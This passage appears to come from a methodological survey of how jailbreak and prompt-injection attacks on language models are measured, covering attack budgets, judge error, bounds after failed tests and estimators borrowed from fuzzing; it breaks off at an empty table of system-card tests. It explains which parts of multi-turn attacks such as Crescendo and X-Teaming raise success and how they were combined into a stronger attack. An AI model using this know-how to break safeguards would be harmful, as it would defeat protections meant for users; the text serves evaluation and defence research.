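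Changing where the attack enters can also change how models rank. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) compared injections in the data an agent reads with injections in schemas, the structured descriptions that accompany its tools. Of 78 pairs of models, 35 ranked in opposite orders in the two tests. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about 39 pairs on average, so the ranking from one test was almost useless for predicting the other.

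### How much can five battles show?

Each combination of scenario, attacker and target in the main experiment had only five battles. Two wins out of five are compatible with a true success rate from 12% to 77%. With 60 battles, the range of uncertainty in the repeated scenarios averaged 18 percentage points instead of 57. The overall rates are more precise because they combine hundreds of battles, but they apply only to the 21 scenarios the researchers selected.

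Results can also vary for reasons other than chance. In a scenario about a game shop, Opus lost all five battles when it attacked Gemini, but it won 10 of 15 in a later experiment on the same scenario. If its true chance of winning was two in three both times, five straight losses would happen in about one of every 240 sets of five battles. Something may have changed between the experiments, such as the hosted models, whose exact versions the researchers couldn't confirm.

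### Does a second attacker find new weaknesses?

Jain and colleagues also counted distinct successful inputs. The three attackers together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many as the best single attacker, depending on the target, but they used three times as many battles.

| Target | Opus 4.6 as attacker | GPT-5.4 as attacker | Gemini 2.5 Pro as attacker | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 15 | 3 | 7 | 25 |
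| GPT-5.4 | 16 | 7 | 7 | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22 | 7 | 24 | 53 |

In every row, the total equals the sum of the three attackers' counts because no two attackers wrote the same input, as expected for free text. Running the best attacker three times would probably have produced more distinct inputs, so these counts don't show that variety among attackers helps.

Counting the scenarios that each attacker won at least once is more informative. Against Opus, the strongest attacker won seven scenarios and the other two added none. Against GPT-5.4, the strongest won eight and the others added one. Against Gemini, the strongest won nine and the others added three. Some of those additions could also come from the extra battles. A fair test would give one attacker the same total budget as all three combined.

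As an attacker, GPT-5.4 won 17 of its 315 battles, compared with 53 for Opus. GPT-5.4 may be worse at attacking, or it may sometimes have refused to write attacks. In preliminary experiments for *ADVERSA* (2026), GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to generate attacks, so the researchers trained their own attacker. If a test doesn't count the attacker's refusals, they can easily make the target look stronger than it is.

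### What fixed sets do well

Developers often want to know whether a change has broken something that used to work. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed set of important cases and past failures whenever the model, the prompt templates or the underlying documents change. Saved attacks are useful here because the target is the same system, or nearly the same. The replay results suggest running each attack several times. If an attack still works two times in three, a single rerun will miss it a third of the time, while three independent reruns will all miss it about 4% of the time.

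Fixed sets also make comparisons cleaner, because every model receives the same inputs. *Thomson* (2026) used a frozen suite of 11,167 cases for every model it compared. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, first as written and then disguised with known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.1% to 18.7%. Testing both versions shows how much of the second figure is due to the jailbreaks and how much the models would have answered anyway.

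They also tried to avoid the problems with saved attacks. The attacks are secret, so developers can't train on them, and models used to create or tune the attacks were supposed to be excluded from testing, though the researchers disclosed that one was included. Still, three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe replies to the disguised requests than to the plain ones, so a real attacker would just send those models the plain request. Maple and colleagues caution that the cause could be real robustness, confusion over the disguised text or errors by the judge.

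An attack can be effective without learning from replies. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), static templates almost never worked on either model, while an adaptive tree search succeeded in 5.0% of attempts on Claude Fable 5 and 8.5% on Claude Opus 4.8. But on the newer Fable 5.1, one-shot persuasion with no feedback succeeded in 7.6% of attempts, close to the 8.8% for the search.

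Fixed prompts also require fewer model calls. Each needs only one call to the target, while the 945 live battles took about 26,400 calls, or 28 per battle. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, left adaptive attacks out of their comparison of commercial models because searching against every target would have cost too much across their many attacks and goals. They treat the static test as a minimum standard, which a model can pass and still be insecure. Failing it is much more informative because it means cheap, widely available methods already work.

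## How much of a success rate is due to the budget and the judge?

Jain and colleagues could measure the effect of feedback because they changed one condition at a time. Papers that introduce new attacks rarely do this. Each attack usually comes with its own query limit, retry rules and judge, so a higher ASR doesn't necessarily mean a better attack.

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt five multi-turn attacks from interchangeable parts to separate these effects. The attacks were Crescendo, FITD, X-Teaming, Chain of Attack (CoA) and ActorBreaker. CoA steers by how close in meaning the target's replies are to the request, and ActorBreaker builds conversations around people or things connected to the request.

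### Five attacks under the same limits

All five attacks used the same attacker model on 159 HarmBench goals, with at most five turns per conversation. Zhang and colleagues first ran each attack roughly as its designers had, with up to 50 exchanges per goal. They then limited every attack to 10 exchanges and allowed no restarts.

They also rescored the results with three judges taken from the original attacks. The CoA and FITD judges give yes-or-no verdicts, and the third uses a five-point scale. Under the stricter rule, an attack counted as a success only if all three judges rated it successful. The table shows the percentage of goals achieved against GPT-5, a model from 2025.

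| Attack | Up to 50 exchanges, own judge | 10 exchanges, own judge | Up to 50 exchanges, three judges | 10 exchanges, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoA | 81.1 | 45.9 | 20.8 | 11.3 |
| FITD | 71.1 | 65.4 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| X-Teaming | 56.6 | 31.8 | 37.7 | 25.2 |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2 | 15.1 | 25.8 | 10.7 |
| Crescendo | 24.1 | 24.8 | 19.0 | 18.3 |

On GPT-5, the best and worst attacks are 57 percentage points apart when each uses its own settings. When the budget and judge are both controlled, the gap is under 18 points and the order changes. CoA drops from first to third, and Crescendo rises from last to second. X-Teaming leads Crescendo by only 11 goals, which could be chance. On the other three targets, GPT-4o and two Llama 3 models, Crescendo rises from fourth to first.

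The budget matters most for X-Teaming and ActorBreaker, which normally start again with a new plan when one fails. The judge matters more for CoA and FITD. With the same budget, FITD's success rate on GPT-4o falls from 86.8% to 17.6% when all three judges must agree.

Crescendo's success rate hardly changes with the budget, and Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that it searches efficiently. That may be partly true, but Crescendo also had few ways to use a larger budget. Even with 50 exchanges, it couldn't restart and could only retry refused messages more often. On GPT-4o it did slightly better with the smaller budget, 79.3% compared with 74.2%. More search shouldn't lower the rate, and the difference is only eight goals, so it may well be due to chance.

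The three-judge rule is also a little unfair to CoA and FITD. An attack stops once its own judge reports a success, so an attack with a lenient judge may stop at a weak answer that it could have improved. It would be fairer to use the same judge for every attack from the start. The three judges also aren't very independent, because all of them are GPT-4o with different instructions. When GPT-4o was the target, it graded its own replies.

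### Which parts of an attack matter?

Zhang and colleagues divide each attack into five modules: the judge, the overall strategy, the part that writes messages, the part that rewrites failed messages, and *flow control*, which decides whether to continue, retry, restart or stop. They started from Crescendo and swapped in the other attacks' modules one at a time. The target was GPT-4o, with up to 20 exchanges per goal.

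Changing the message writer affected success the most, and replacing Crescendo's lowered it substantially. Changes to rewriting and flow control had moderate effects. The two strongest message writers, from Crescendo and X-Teaming, read the target's replies before writing the next message, while the other three attacks write their messages in advance.

This ranking of modules is less certain than it sounds, partly because the researchers had to simplify some modules to make them fit together. For example, FITD lost one of its two ways of rewriting messages, while Crescendo's modules were unchanged. Crescendo's message writer may also have had an advantage because the first round of swaps tested it with Crescendo's other modules.

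They next asked whether an attacker needs a list of different strategies. X-Teaming's message writer followed a new strategy in each run, while Crescendo's message writer used the same instructions every time and relied on random variation in the attacker model's output. Both had up to 15 runs per goal, with the same rewriting and flow control. Crescendo's writer succeeded on most of its goals within the first few runs. X-Teaming's writer improved more slowly but reached about the same success rate by the end.

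A comparison of the messages suggests why. On GPT-4o, opening messages from different runs had an average similarity of 0.81 with Crescendo's writer and 0.77 with X-Teaming's, where 1 means the same meaning. Over all turns, the averages were 0.82 and 0.81. X-Teaming's named strategies made the openings slightly more varied, but its conversations then became more alike, perhaps because they were all heading toward the same request.

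Zhang and colleagues combined Crescendo's message writer with X-Teaming's rewriting and flow control to make CrescendoX, which beat both source attacks on 19 of 21 targets. Against GPT-5, it succeeded on 38.7% of goals, compared with 32.7% for X-Teaming and 25.2% for Crescendo. It lost to Crescendo on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and won on Gemini 3 Pro by a single goal.

This many wins are unlikely to be luck, but some of the gain may come from the judge. In this test, only the five-point judge determined whether an attack succeeded. X-Teaming's flow control moves on only when that judge's score is higher than the best so far, while Crescendo's retries only after an outright refusal. CrescendoX therefore optimizes more strongly than Crescendo for the score that determines success. Rescoring its replies with all three judges would show how much this affects the result.

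### Why search magnifies judge errors

A larger budget and a lenient judge both raise the success rate, but only the budget helps a real attacker. An attacker who tries 50 times gets more forbidden answers than one who tries once, but gains nothing from a reply that the judge wrongly approves.

The effects of the budget and the judge are hard to separate because every extra reply gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. As in the calculation for GPTFuzzer's judge, if a judge wrongly approves 1% of failed replies and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false success is 39.5% over 50 failed replies and 63% over 100 ($1 - 0.99^{100}$). With 100 replies per goal, an attack that never works can therefore be scored as successful on most goals, even though the judge is right about 99% of failed replies.

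Larger budgets also make each reported success less likely to be real. Suppose an attack has 100 goals. Each attempt has a 20% chance of working on half of them, and no attempt works on the rest. The judge recognizes every real success but wrongly approves 1% of failures. After one attempt per goal, it reports about 11 successes, of which 8% are false. If the attacker keeps trying each goal until the judge approves a reply or 100 attempts run out, it reports about 82, of which 41% are false. The easy goals succeed early, so most of the later attempts go to goals where the judge can only approve a reply by mistake.

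*Agentic Security* (2026) describes how bad this can get with a crude judge. An automated test reported many jailbreaks, but most turned out to be refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. The paper uses Bayes' rule to calculate the share of reported successes that are real:

$$\frac{\pi\eta}{\pi\eta + (1-\pi)\phi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of attempts that really succeed, $\eta$ is the share of real successes the judge catches, and $\phi$ is the share of failures it wrongly approves. For the pattern-matching judges built into many testing tools, the paper estimates $\eta$ at about 0.9 and $\phi$ at about 0.3. If 5% of attempts really succeed, only 14% of the successes such a judge reports are real. For 90% of them to be real, the judge could wrongly approve no more than about 0.5% of failures.

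A judge's mistakes tend to cluster, so repeating an attack may add fewer false successes than it would if the mistakes were independent. Search can also increase false successes, because an attacker that uses the judge's score will move toward whatever the judge overrates, as the attacker that repeated strings against StruQ did.

### Do many turns protect against a bad judge?

*ATTCK-R* (Rahman, Rohde and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack of the same name that plans a conversation of up to eight turns and makes up to three attempts per goal, resuming a failed conversation from a promising point. A judge rates every reply as no violation, a violation or a severe violation, and a single severe rating counts as success.

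From their validation data, they estimate that the judge wrongly reports a severe violation about 5% of the time and any violation about 12% of the time. For a typical successful conversation of 4.5 turns, they bound the chance of a false success by

$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.12^{3.5} \approx 0.051$$

The first term stands for one false severe verdict, and the second for a run of milder mistakes over the other turns. They conclude that about 95% of their reported successes are real.

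But the first term allows for only one mistaken severe verdict per conversation, while the attack stops at the first severe verdict on any turn. If mistakes are independent, as the bound assumes, a 5% error rate gives a 34% chance of a false success over eight turns, and 71% over the 24 replies that three full attempts could produce. Milder mistakes don't matter because they can't end the attack.

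The true figure is probably well below 71%, because ATTCK-R reported success on only 45% of goals against Llama 3.1 8B. If failed runs used all 24 replies, independent errors on about 2.5% of replies would be enough to produce all of those successes. So either the judge makes severe mistakes on fewer than 5% of replies, or its mistakes cluster in the same conversations. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that the errors are probably correlated and call their bounds rough estimates.

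The conclusion also confuses the chance that a failed attack is counted as a success with the share of reported successes that are false. Suppose an attack really achieves 20 of 100 goals and the judge wrongly approves 5% of the other 80. That makes 24 reported successes, of which 4, or about 17%, are false.

Many turns do help with the opposite mistake, where the judge misses a real violation, because the attacker carries on and may get another. A judge that misses 15% of violations will miss two in a row only about 2% of the time if its errors are independent.

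More replies can also help against false successes if the rule requires more than one approval. If the judge wrongly approves 1% of failed replies, the chance of a false success over 100 failed replies falls from 63% when the rule requires one approval to 26% when it requires two and 8% when it requires three. However, an attack that works only once no longer counts as a success.

Judge error also matters for ATTCK-R's comparison with other attacks. Its average ASR of 70.6% is 3.4 percentage points above X-Teaming's. Rahman and colleagues argue that this gap is meaningful because every attack had the same judge, but they write in their implementation notes that X-Teaming kept its own GPT-4o scorer, with scores of 4 or 5 out of 5 treated as severe. A difference between two judges could easily produce a 3.4-point lead.

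### How reliable are judges on attack replies?

Researchers usually validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels on a fixed set of replies. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) argues that this is weak evidence of the judge's accuracy on the replies that attacks produce, which may be garbled, come from a model the judge has never been tested on, or concern a subject where harm is hard to recognize.

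The study ran several attacks on four open-weight models and collected 6,642 replies that StrongREJECT, a widely used automated judge, had flagged as harmful. Human raters found only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful, by the paper's counts, though its text gives 78% for that group, apparently by mistake. Four other judges did only slightly better than chance, on average, on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies.

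That result is partly due to how the researchers chose the replies. One judge had already flagged them all, so the set left out the many failed replies that this judge had correctly rejected, which are probably easier for other judges too. The four judges were also specialized classifiers from 2024 or earlier, so a stronger model might do better. But a search selects replies in much the same way, discarding the obvious failures and keeping the ones a judge flags, so accuracy on difficult cases matters more than overall accuracy.

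False successes especially inflated the success rate of Best-of-N, an attack that makes small random changes to a request and tries up to 10,000 versions. When the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of its reported successes that people confirmed, the comparison between attacks changed considerably. The researchers recommend collecting several approved replies for each goal before trusting the result.

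Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue for repeated sampling in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*. With the same amount of computation, they found that drawing many replies raised success by up to 37 percentage points compared with using nearly all the computation to improve the prompt. They scored the replies with StrongREJECT, which they describe as designed to give few false successes, but in *A Coin Flip for Safety* people confirmed only 22% of the replies it had flagged. Repeated sampling can raise the measured success rate both by producing more real successes and by collecting more of the judge's mistakes, and human labels are needed to tell how much each contributes to a particular result.

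Judges also miss real successes. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of the replies could raise the share of harmful replies a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. Changes designed to fool the judges made some of them miss every harmful reply. A low success rate may therefore be due to the judge's errors rather than the target's strength.

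A second judge can catch some of these errors, but it is a weaker check when the first judge has guided the search. *REPRO* (2026) reports a 100% success rate for an attack that evolves its prompts, and two other judges reproduced the figure. But the paper says this agreement can't limit the share of false successes, because the search may have found replies that fool judges in general. *AMT-X*, whose judges also steer the attacker, treats its success rate as an upper bound on what an attacker without access to those judges could achieve. People could directly estimate how many of the reported successes are false by checking a random sample.

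### When can two success rates be compared?

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for comparing success rates. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and each estimate must be accurate. They liken violating the first condition to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for one treatment and three-year survival for another. Larger samples wouldn't make that comparison fair.

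A 2023 paper reported that its own attack succeeded on 89% of requests against Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for Greedy Coordinate Gradient. Its attack kept the best of 392 replies to each request, generated with 49 different model settings, while Greedy Coordinate Gradient got one reply. If each try has an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 tries will succeed 98% of the time.

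Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment to see whether the settings themselves helped. With one reply per request, success stayed around 20% for all but the most random settings. When they counted the best of 49 replies, success rose as the output became more random. Randomness made some requests less likely to succeed and raised others from almost no chance to a small one. These changes canceled out in the average for one reply, but a small chance per reply becomes much larger over 49 replies.

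They suggest comparing any attack that gets many tries with a baseline that repeats the plain request just as many times. Against Llama 2 7B, repeating each plain request 50 times succeeded on 83% of them, close to the 88% that the best of 17 jailbreaks had achieved in an earlier study with a different judge. But the 83% overstates the case for repetition because, by their own analysis, many of the 160 requests weren't harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps.

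Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test on 50 requests that were more clearly harmful. Llama 2 7B refused all of them when asked once. After 100 repeats with no jailbreak, the success rate was 100% according to a judge that only looked for refusal phrases, 50% according to a language model with detailed scoring instructions, and about 42% according to an informal human check. Plain repetition is a serious baseline, but half of its apparent success here was due to the weakest judge.

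Using the same judge for both rates doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, the reported rate for single replies is on average

$$\text{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \text{FPR} \cdot (1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly approves. Suppose two models both fail half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's replies. If it catches 76% of successes and wrongly approves 16% of failures on the first model, the reported rate is 46%. If the figures for the second model are 90% and 30%, the reported rate is 60%. The second model looks less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on it.

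A judge's errors can also differ between attacks. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate a request into a language with little training data and translate the reply back. This type of attack had the highest success rate of eight with the refusal-phrase judge (96.0%) and the lowest with the language-model judge (2.7%). For one target, 31 of the 50 replies they reviewed had only translated the request back into English. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the judge's accuracy separately for each target and each attack.

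Changing the budget reversed a ranking too. On Vicuna 7B, an attack that rewrites requests beat one based on nested fictional scenes by 64% to 32%. When Nguyen and colleagues limited each attack to five replies per goal, the nested-scene attack won by 66% to 16%. The change also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

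Even with the same budget and an accurate judge, a single success rate can hide how much an attack depends on its settings. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes reporting the spread across variants of an attack, along with the share of requests on which at least one variant succeeds. Two variants that each succeed on half the requests could together succeed on anywhere from 50% to 100% of them. Published averages rarely include enough detail to calculate this combined share.

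*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, avoids comparing numbers between papers when differences in method change what the numbers measure. It recommends that testers fix the number of attempts in advance, which would also stop them from extending a search until the judge counts an attempt as a success.

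## What can be concluded when an attack finds nothing?

If no attempt succeeds, the chance of success may still be above zero, even when the tester set the number of attempts in advance and chose a good judge. How high it could be depends on the number of attempts, how much they differed from each other, and who made them.

### Three hundred failures

Suppose every attempt has the same probability $p$ of success, whatever happened in the other attempts. The chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is then

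$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ = 0.2%, a test of 300 attempts finds nothing 55% of the time, while an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has an 86% chance of succeeding at least once. A successful attack after a clean test would therefore not be surprising.

The same formula gives an upper bound on $p$ when a test finds nothing. If the success rate were 1%, 300 attempts in a row would all fail only about 5% of the time, so the 95% upper bound after 300 failures is 1%. For $n$ failures, the bound is close to $3/n$.

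An upper bound of 1% on an attack's success rate is a weak guarantee, because at that rate an attacker with 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed. To show with 95% confidence that such an attacker has at most a 5% chance of succeeding even once, a tester would need about 58,000 failures in a row.

The bound also assumes that the judge never misses a success. If it catches only 80% of them, the limit after 300 failures rises from 1% to 1.25%. Similarity between attempts can weaken the bound much more. If a target always gives the same reply to the same prompt, 300 repeats of that prompt count as a single attempt, and the upper bound after one failed attempt is 95%. To check for this, *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends counting the distinct replies for each goal and dividing by the number of attempts. In its main experiments the result was between 0.97 and 1, so nearly every attempt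 produced a new reply.

Spreading attempts over several goals causes a similar problem. If a tester makes ten attempts at each of 30 goals, and success depends almost entirely on the goal, the test has closer to 30 independent observations than to 300. The bound is then about 9.5%.

### How success grows with more attempts

Goals differ in difficulty, so real success curves rise more slowly than the formula predicts. Suppose each attempt has a 0.4% chance of success on half of the goals and no chance on the rest. The average is still 0.2%, but 1,000 attempts per goal would achieve only 49% of the goals.

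Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) measured such curves in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, allowing up to 10,000 attempts per goal. Their attack, Best-of-N, makes small random changes to a request, and people checked every reply that the judge flagged. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered none of 159 harmful requests when asked each one once in plain words. With 10,000 altered versions of each request, the attack succeeded on 50%.

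Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the attack succeeded on 41% of goals within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. If all the goals had been equally hard, the first figure would have implied more than 99% by attempt 1,000. Hughes and colleagues found that a different formula fitted well:

$$-\log(\text{ASR}) = aN^{-b}$$

Here ASR is the share of goals broken within $N$ attempts, and $a$ and $b$ are constants estimated for each model. A curve through the two Sonnet figures has $a \approx 3.2$ and $b \approx 0.28$, and reaches 90% at roughly 200,000 attempts per goal. To test the formula, the researchers fitted it to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the final success rate after 7,200 or 10,000. The predictions were off by 4.6 percentage points on average, and tended to be too low for models that were easy to break.

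A mixture of easy and hard goals can produce this shape. If the success chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, the share of unbroken goals eventually shrinks in proportion to a power of $N$. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) describes forecasts from 100 attempts to 1,000 that rely on this assumption, but reports that the measured curves don't follow a clean power law. Other researchers had found that success speeds up at very large $N$, and the paper suggests that short goal lists could explain this. With a list of 159 goals, a search that is close to breaking the hardest one has no harder goals left to slow it down.

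The formula's predicted success rate always reaches 100% eventually, so a good fit isn't evidence that an attacker could break every goal. The formula also can't be fitted to a test with no successes, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

Unlike best-of-N, the search in *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) learns from its failures, basing new attempts on earlier ones with high scores. The table gives the percentage of 50 HarmBench goals it achieved against gpt-oss-120b, along with two predictions for 100 attempts. The first prediction is based on the result at 10 attempts and the assumption that all goals are equally hard. The second comes from a best-of-N curve through the results at 10 and 50 attempts.

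| Reply counted as a success | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts | Predicted for 100, equal goals | Predicted for 100, best-of-N curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly complete or better | 40% | 74% | 90% | 99% | 83% |
| Complete | 28% | 46% | 72% | 96% | 53% |

Of the 30 goals that withstood ten attempts, 25 had yielded at least a nearly complete answer by attempt 100. The equal-goals prediction was too high and the best-of-N curve too low, especially for complete answers. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues conclude that most gains come early, but the search found complete answers to nine more goals between attempts 10 and 50, and to 13 more between attempts 50 and 100. With only 50 goals, the larger later gain could be chance, but we would also expect it from a search that improves as it goes.

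### Forecasting a success nobody has seen

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information out of failed prompts by estimating each one's *elicitation probability*, the chance that it would produce the forbidden behavior if sent again. A tester can estimate this by sampling many replies, or calculate the probability of one particular harmful reply directly from the model's word probabilities. Two prompts that each failed once may have chances of 1% and one in a billion. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) likewise warns that a prompt can look safe after a few samples and still sometimes produce a harmful reply. A prompt that works 1% of the time will fail ten times in a row about 90% of the time.

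The forecast uses only the most dangerous prompts. It converts each elicitation probability $p$ into a score,

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

and fits a straight line to the ten highest scores:

$$\log \Pr(\psi > x) = ax + b$$

The left side is the logarithm of the share of prompts that score above $x$. Extending the line gives the score that only one prompt in 10,000 or 100,000 should exceed. Along this line, $-\log p$ for the best prompt shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts. Suppose the best of 100 prompts works 0.1% of the time and the best of 1,000 works 1% of the time. The line predicts about 4.6% for the best of 10,000 and 13% for the best of 100,000.

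In their main test, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast how effective the best of 10,000 to 90,000 others would be on Claude models from 2024 and their untuned versions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

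The forecasts were still off by a factor of about 50 on average. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by an average factor of at least 3,000. Most of these misses involved very small probabilities, since the average absolute error was below two percentage points.

In a smaller test that came closer to real use, the researchers sampled at least 100 replies per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a revealing keyword. Their forecasts of the best prompt's success rate were off by 17 percentage points on average. Three times out of four, they correctly predicted whether that rate would exceed 50%. The forecasts are useful as a warning but too imprecise to certify a model as safe.

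Sampling so many replies takes a lot of compute when the behavior is very rare. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes estimating such small probabilities with less compute by searching the model's internal activity, and suggests using the estimates in this kind of forecast.

The forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same source as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues note that real attackers may adjust their prompts to the model, but leave that case to later work.

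### Counting species

Software testers face the same question when a fuzzer runs for a week without a crash. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrowed an answer from ecology. An ecologist who catches insects in a forest never finds every species, but can estimate how many are missing from the number that turned up only once. Böhme treats each input as an insect and each path through the program as a species. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next input follows a new path is

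$$\hat{U} = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs so far and $f_1$ is the number of paths that exactly one input has followed. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it while breaking German naval codes in the Second World War, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* explains.

Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL on a library that reads JPEG images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, which puts the estimated chance that the next input takes a new path at 7 in a million. After 24 hours, the estimate had fallen to 0.8 in a million. A crash on an unseen path would count as a new path, so the estimate is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input causes a crash.

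If AFL had drawn its inputs independently, the $3/n$ rule would have given a limit after 24 hours about 30 times lower than the Good–Turing figure. The Good–Turing figure is higher because it covers all new behavior, harmless or not, which makes it more useful for judging whether a search has anything left to discover.

For a jailbreak test, the estimate depends on what the tester counts as a species. Suppose a test produces 300 replies, all refusals. If the only species are refusals and successes, no species appears exactly once, so the estimated risk is zero. If every differently worded reply is a species, nearly all of them appear once and the estimate is close to 100%. If the tester sorts the replies into 20 kinds of behavior and six kinds appear once, the estimate is 2%, but another tester with different categories could get a different figure from the same replies.

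Good–Turing can also overestimate the risk. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) describe an imaginary program in which the 100th input reaches a long stretch of new code. If each block of code is a species, the number of species seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by the 100 inputs gives an estimate of 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Their correction counts the *inputs* that reached at least one block seen only once, which gives 3 in 100. On real programs, this cut the typical error to a fifth of what it was.

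A longer search gives diminishing returns. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, ran two fuzzers on almost 300 programs and calculated what faster machines would have found. With twice the computing power, a fuzzer finds the same bugs in half the time. But the computing power needed to find more bugs in the same time grows exponentially with the number of additional bugs. If jailbreak searches behave similarly, a failed search gives some reassurance about attackers who use the same method, because an attacker with twice the tester's budget probably won't find much more.

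### When the search learns

These estimates are simplest when every input comes from the same unchanging source. AFL doesn't meet this condition, by design, because each discovery changes the inputs it tries next. In the earlier example of a program that checks four secret bytes, a fuzzer that has found the first three needs at most 256 more guesses, so its many early failures are a poor guide to its chance of success on the next try.

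*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls this problem *adaptive bias*. It found that estimators designed for fuzzers that don't learn can't be trusted for fuzzers that do, because they substantially underestimate the risk. An engineer who relies on them may stop testing when a safe result would require a test orders of magnitude longer. In a small example from Böhme's earlier JPEG experiment, an ecological formula predicted ten minutes into the run that the fuzzer AFL would cover 71.7% of the program's statements by minute 15, but AFL covered 83.3%.

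Jailbreak agents can learn too, as the attackers with a record of earlier attempts did in the experiment by Jain and colleagues. After 300 failures, such an agent may have improved, so those failures don't put an upper bound on the success rate of attempt 301. If the tester repeats the whole run often enough and every attempt fails, the results do put an upper bound on the average success rate over runs of the same length.

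Liyanage, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, developed a partial correction for fuzzers:

1. Cut out many short stretches of the run, during which the fuzzer changes little.
2. Shuffle the inputs in each stretch, so that they resemble draws from one fixed source.
3. Estimate the rate of new discoveries in each shuffled stretch.
4. Plot the estimates against time with both on logarithmic scales, fit a straight line and extend it.

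On four of five programs, this made the prediction error at least ten times smaller than with the standard ecological formula. But the straight line is only an observed pattern, and it can't be used to predict a sudden breakthrough.

Learning can also narrow a search and make it look finished. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), a trained attacker's prompts for the same goal became 37% to 39% less varied by round 12, while its success rate stayed above its starting level. The drop in variety was smaller after adjusting for prompt length, and without a comparison group, the study could not establish the cause. Still, an attacker like this would keep producing familiar replies, so a Good–Turing estimate would fall even if other approaches still worked.

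Researchers have begun to apply these estimates to AI models. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper bound on the combined probability of all failure types not yet found in testing. The bound holds even if testers use the results so far to decide when to stop, whereas an earlier method from the same year used Good–Turing with a fixed number of tests. The new bound still requires independent draws from one source. No published study seems to have applied the corrections for adaptive bias to a jailbreak agent.

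### A bound for one attacker

If 300 independent attempts by a particular attacker all fail, the developer can report that this attacker's success rate on similar goals is probably below 1% per attempt. If the attacker learns from earlier attempts, the developer should count whole runs instead, and 20 failed runs show only that the success rate is probably below 14% per run.

A failed attack is also hard to interpret unless the same attacker can break the undefended model. In the large repeat test of prompt-injection defenses, most attacks failed even without a defense.

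Even a well-supported upper bound on one attacker's success rate doesn't apply to a stronger attacker. In Google DeepMind's tests, the three Flash models failed as attackers against Gemini 4 Argon in all 100 scenarios, so each one's success rate on similar scenarios is at most about 3%. With the same number of queries, Argon's own agents succeeded at more than four times that rate. Testing the Flash models on thousands more scenarios would have tightened the bound on their own success rate without revealing that Argon's was higher.

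## How do AI developers and government institutes test today?

How much a clean test is worth therefore depends on which attackers developers use before they release a model. Companies describe these tests in *system cards*, long reports that they publish with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, covers a model that attacks the target automatically, hired human testers, a commercial attack program and saved attacks from public competitions. (A newer version followed in November, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced.)

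Fable 5.1 is a language model with classifiers that block dangerous requests about cybersecurity and biology. Vetted organizations can use the same model with looser safeguards under the name Mythos 5.1. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable, an older model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, can answer instead. This *fallback* explains some of the strangest results.

The table lists the main tests of Fable 5.1's safeguards. The last four concern indirect prompt injection. *Probes* are detectors that look for planted instructions in the data an agent reads, and *auto mode* adds a classifier that checks the agent's actions.

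| Test | Attacker | Adapted to Fable 5.1? | Budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
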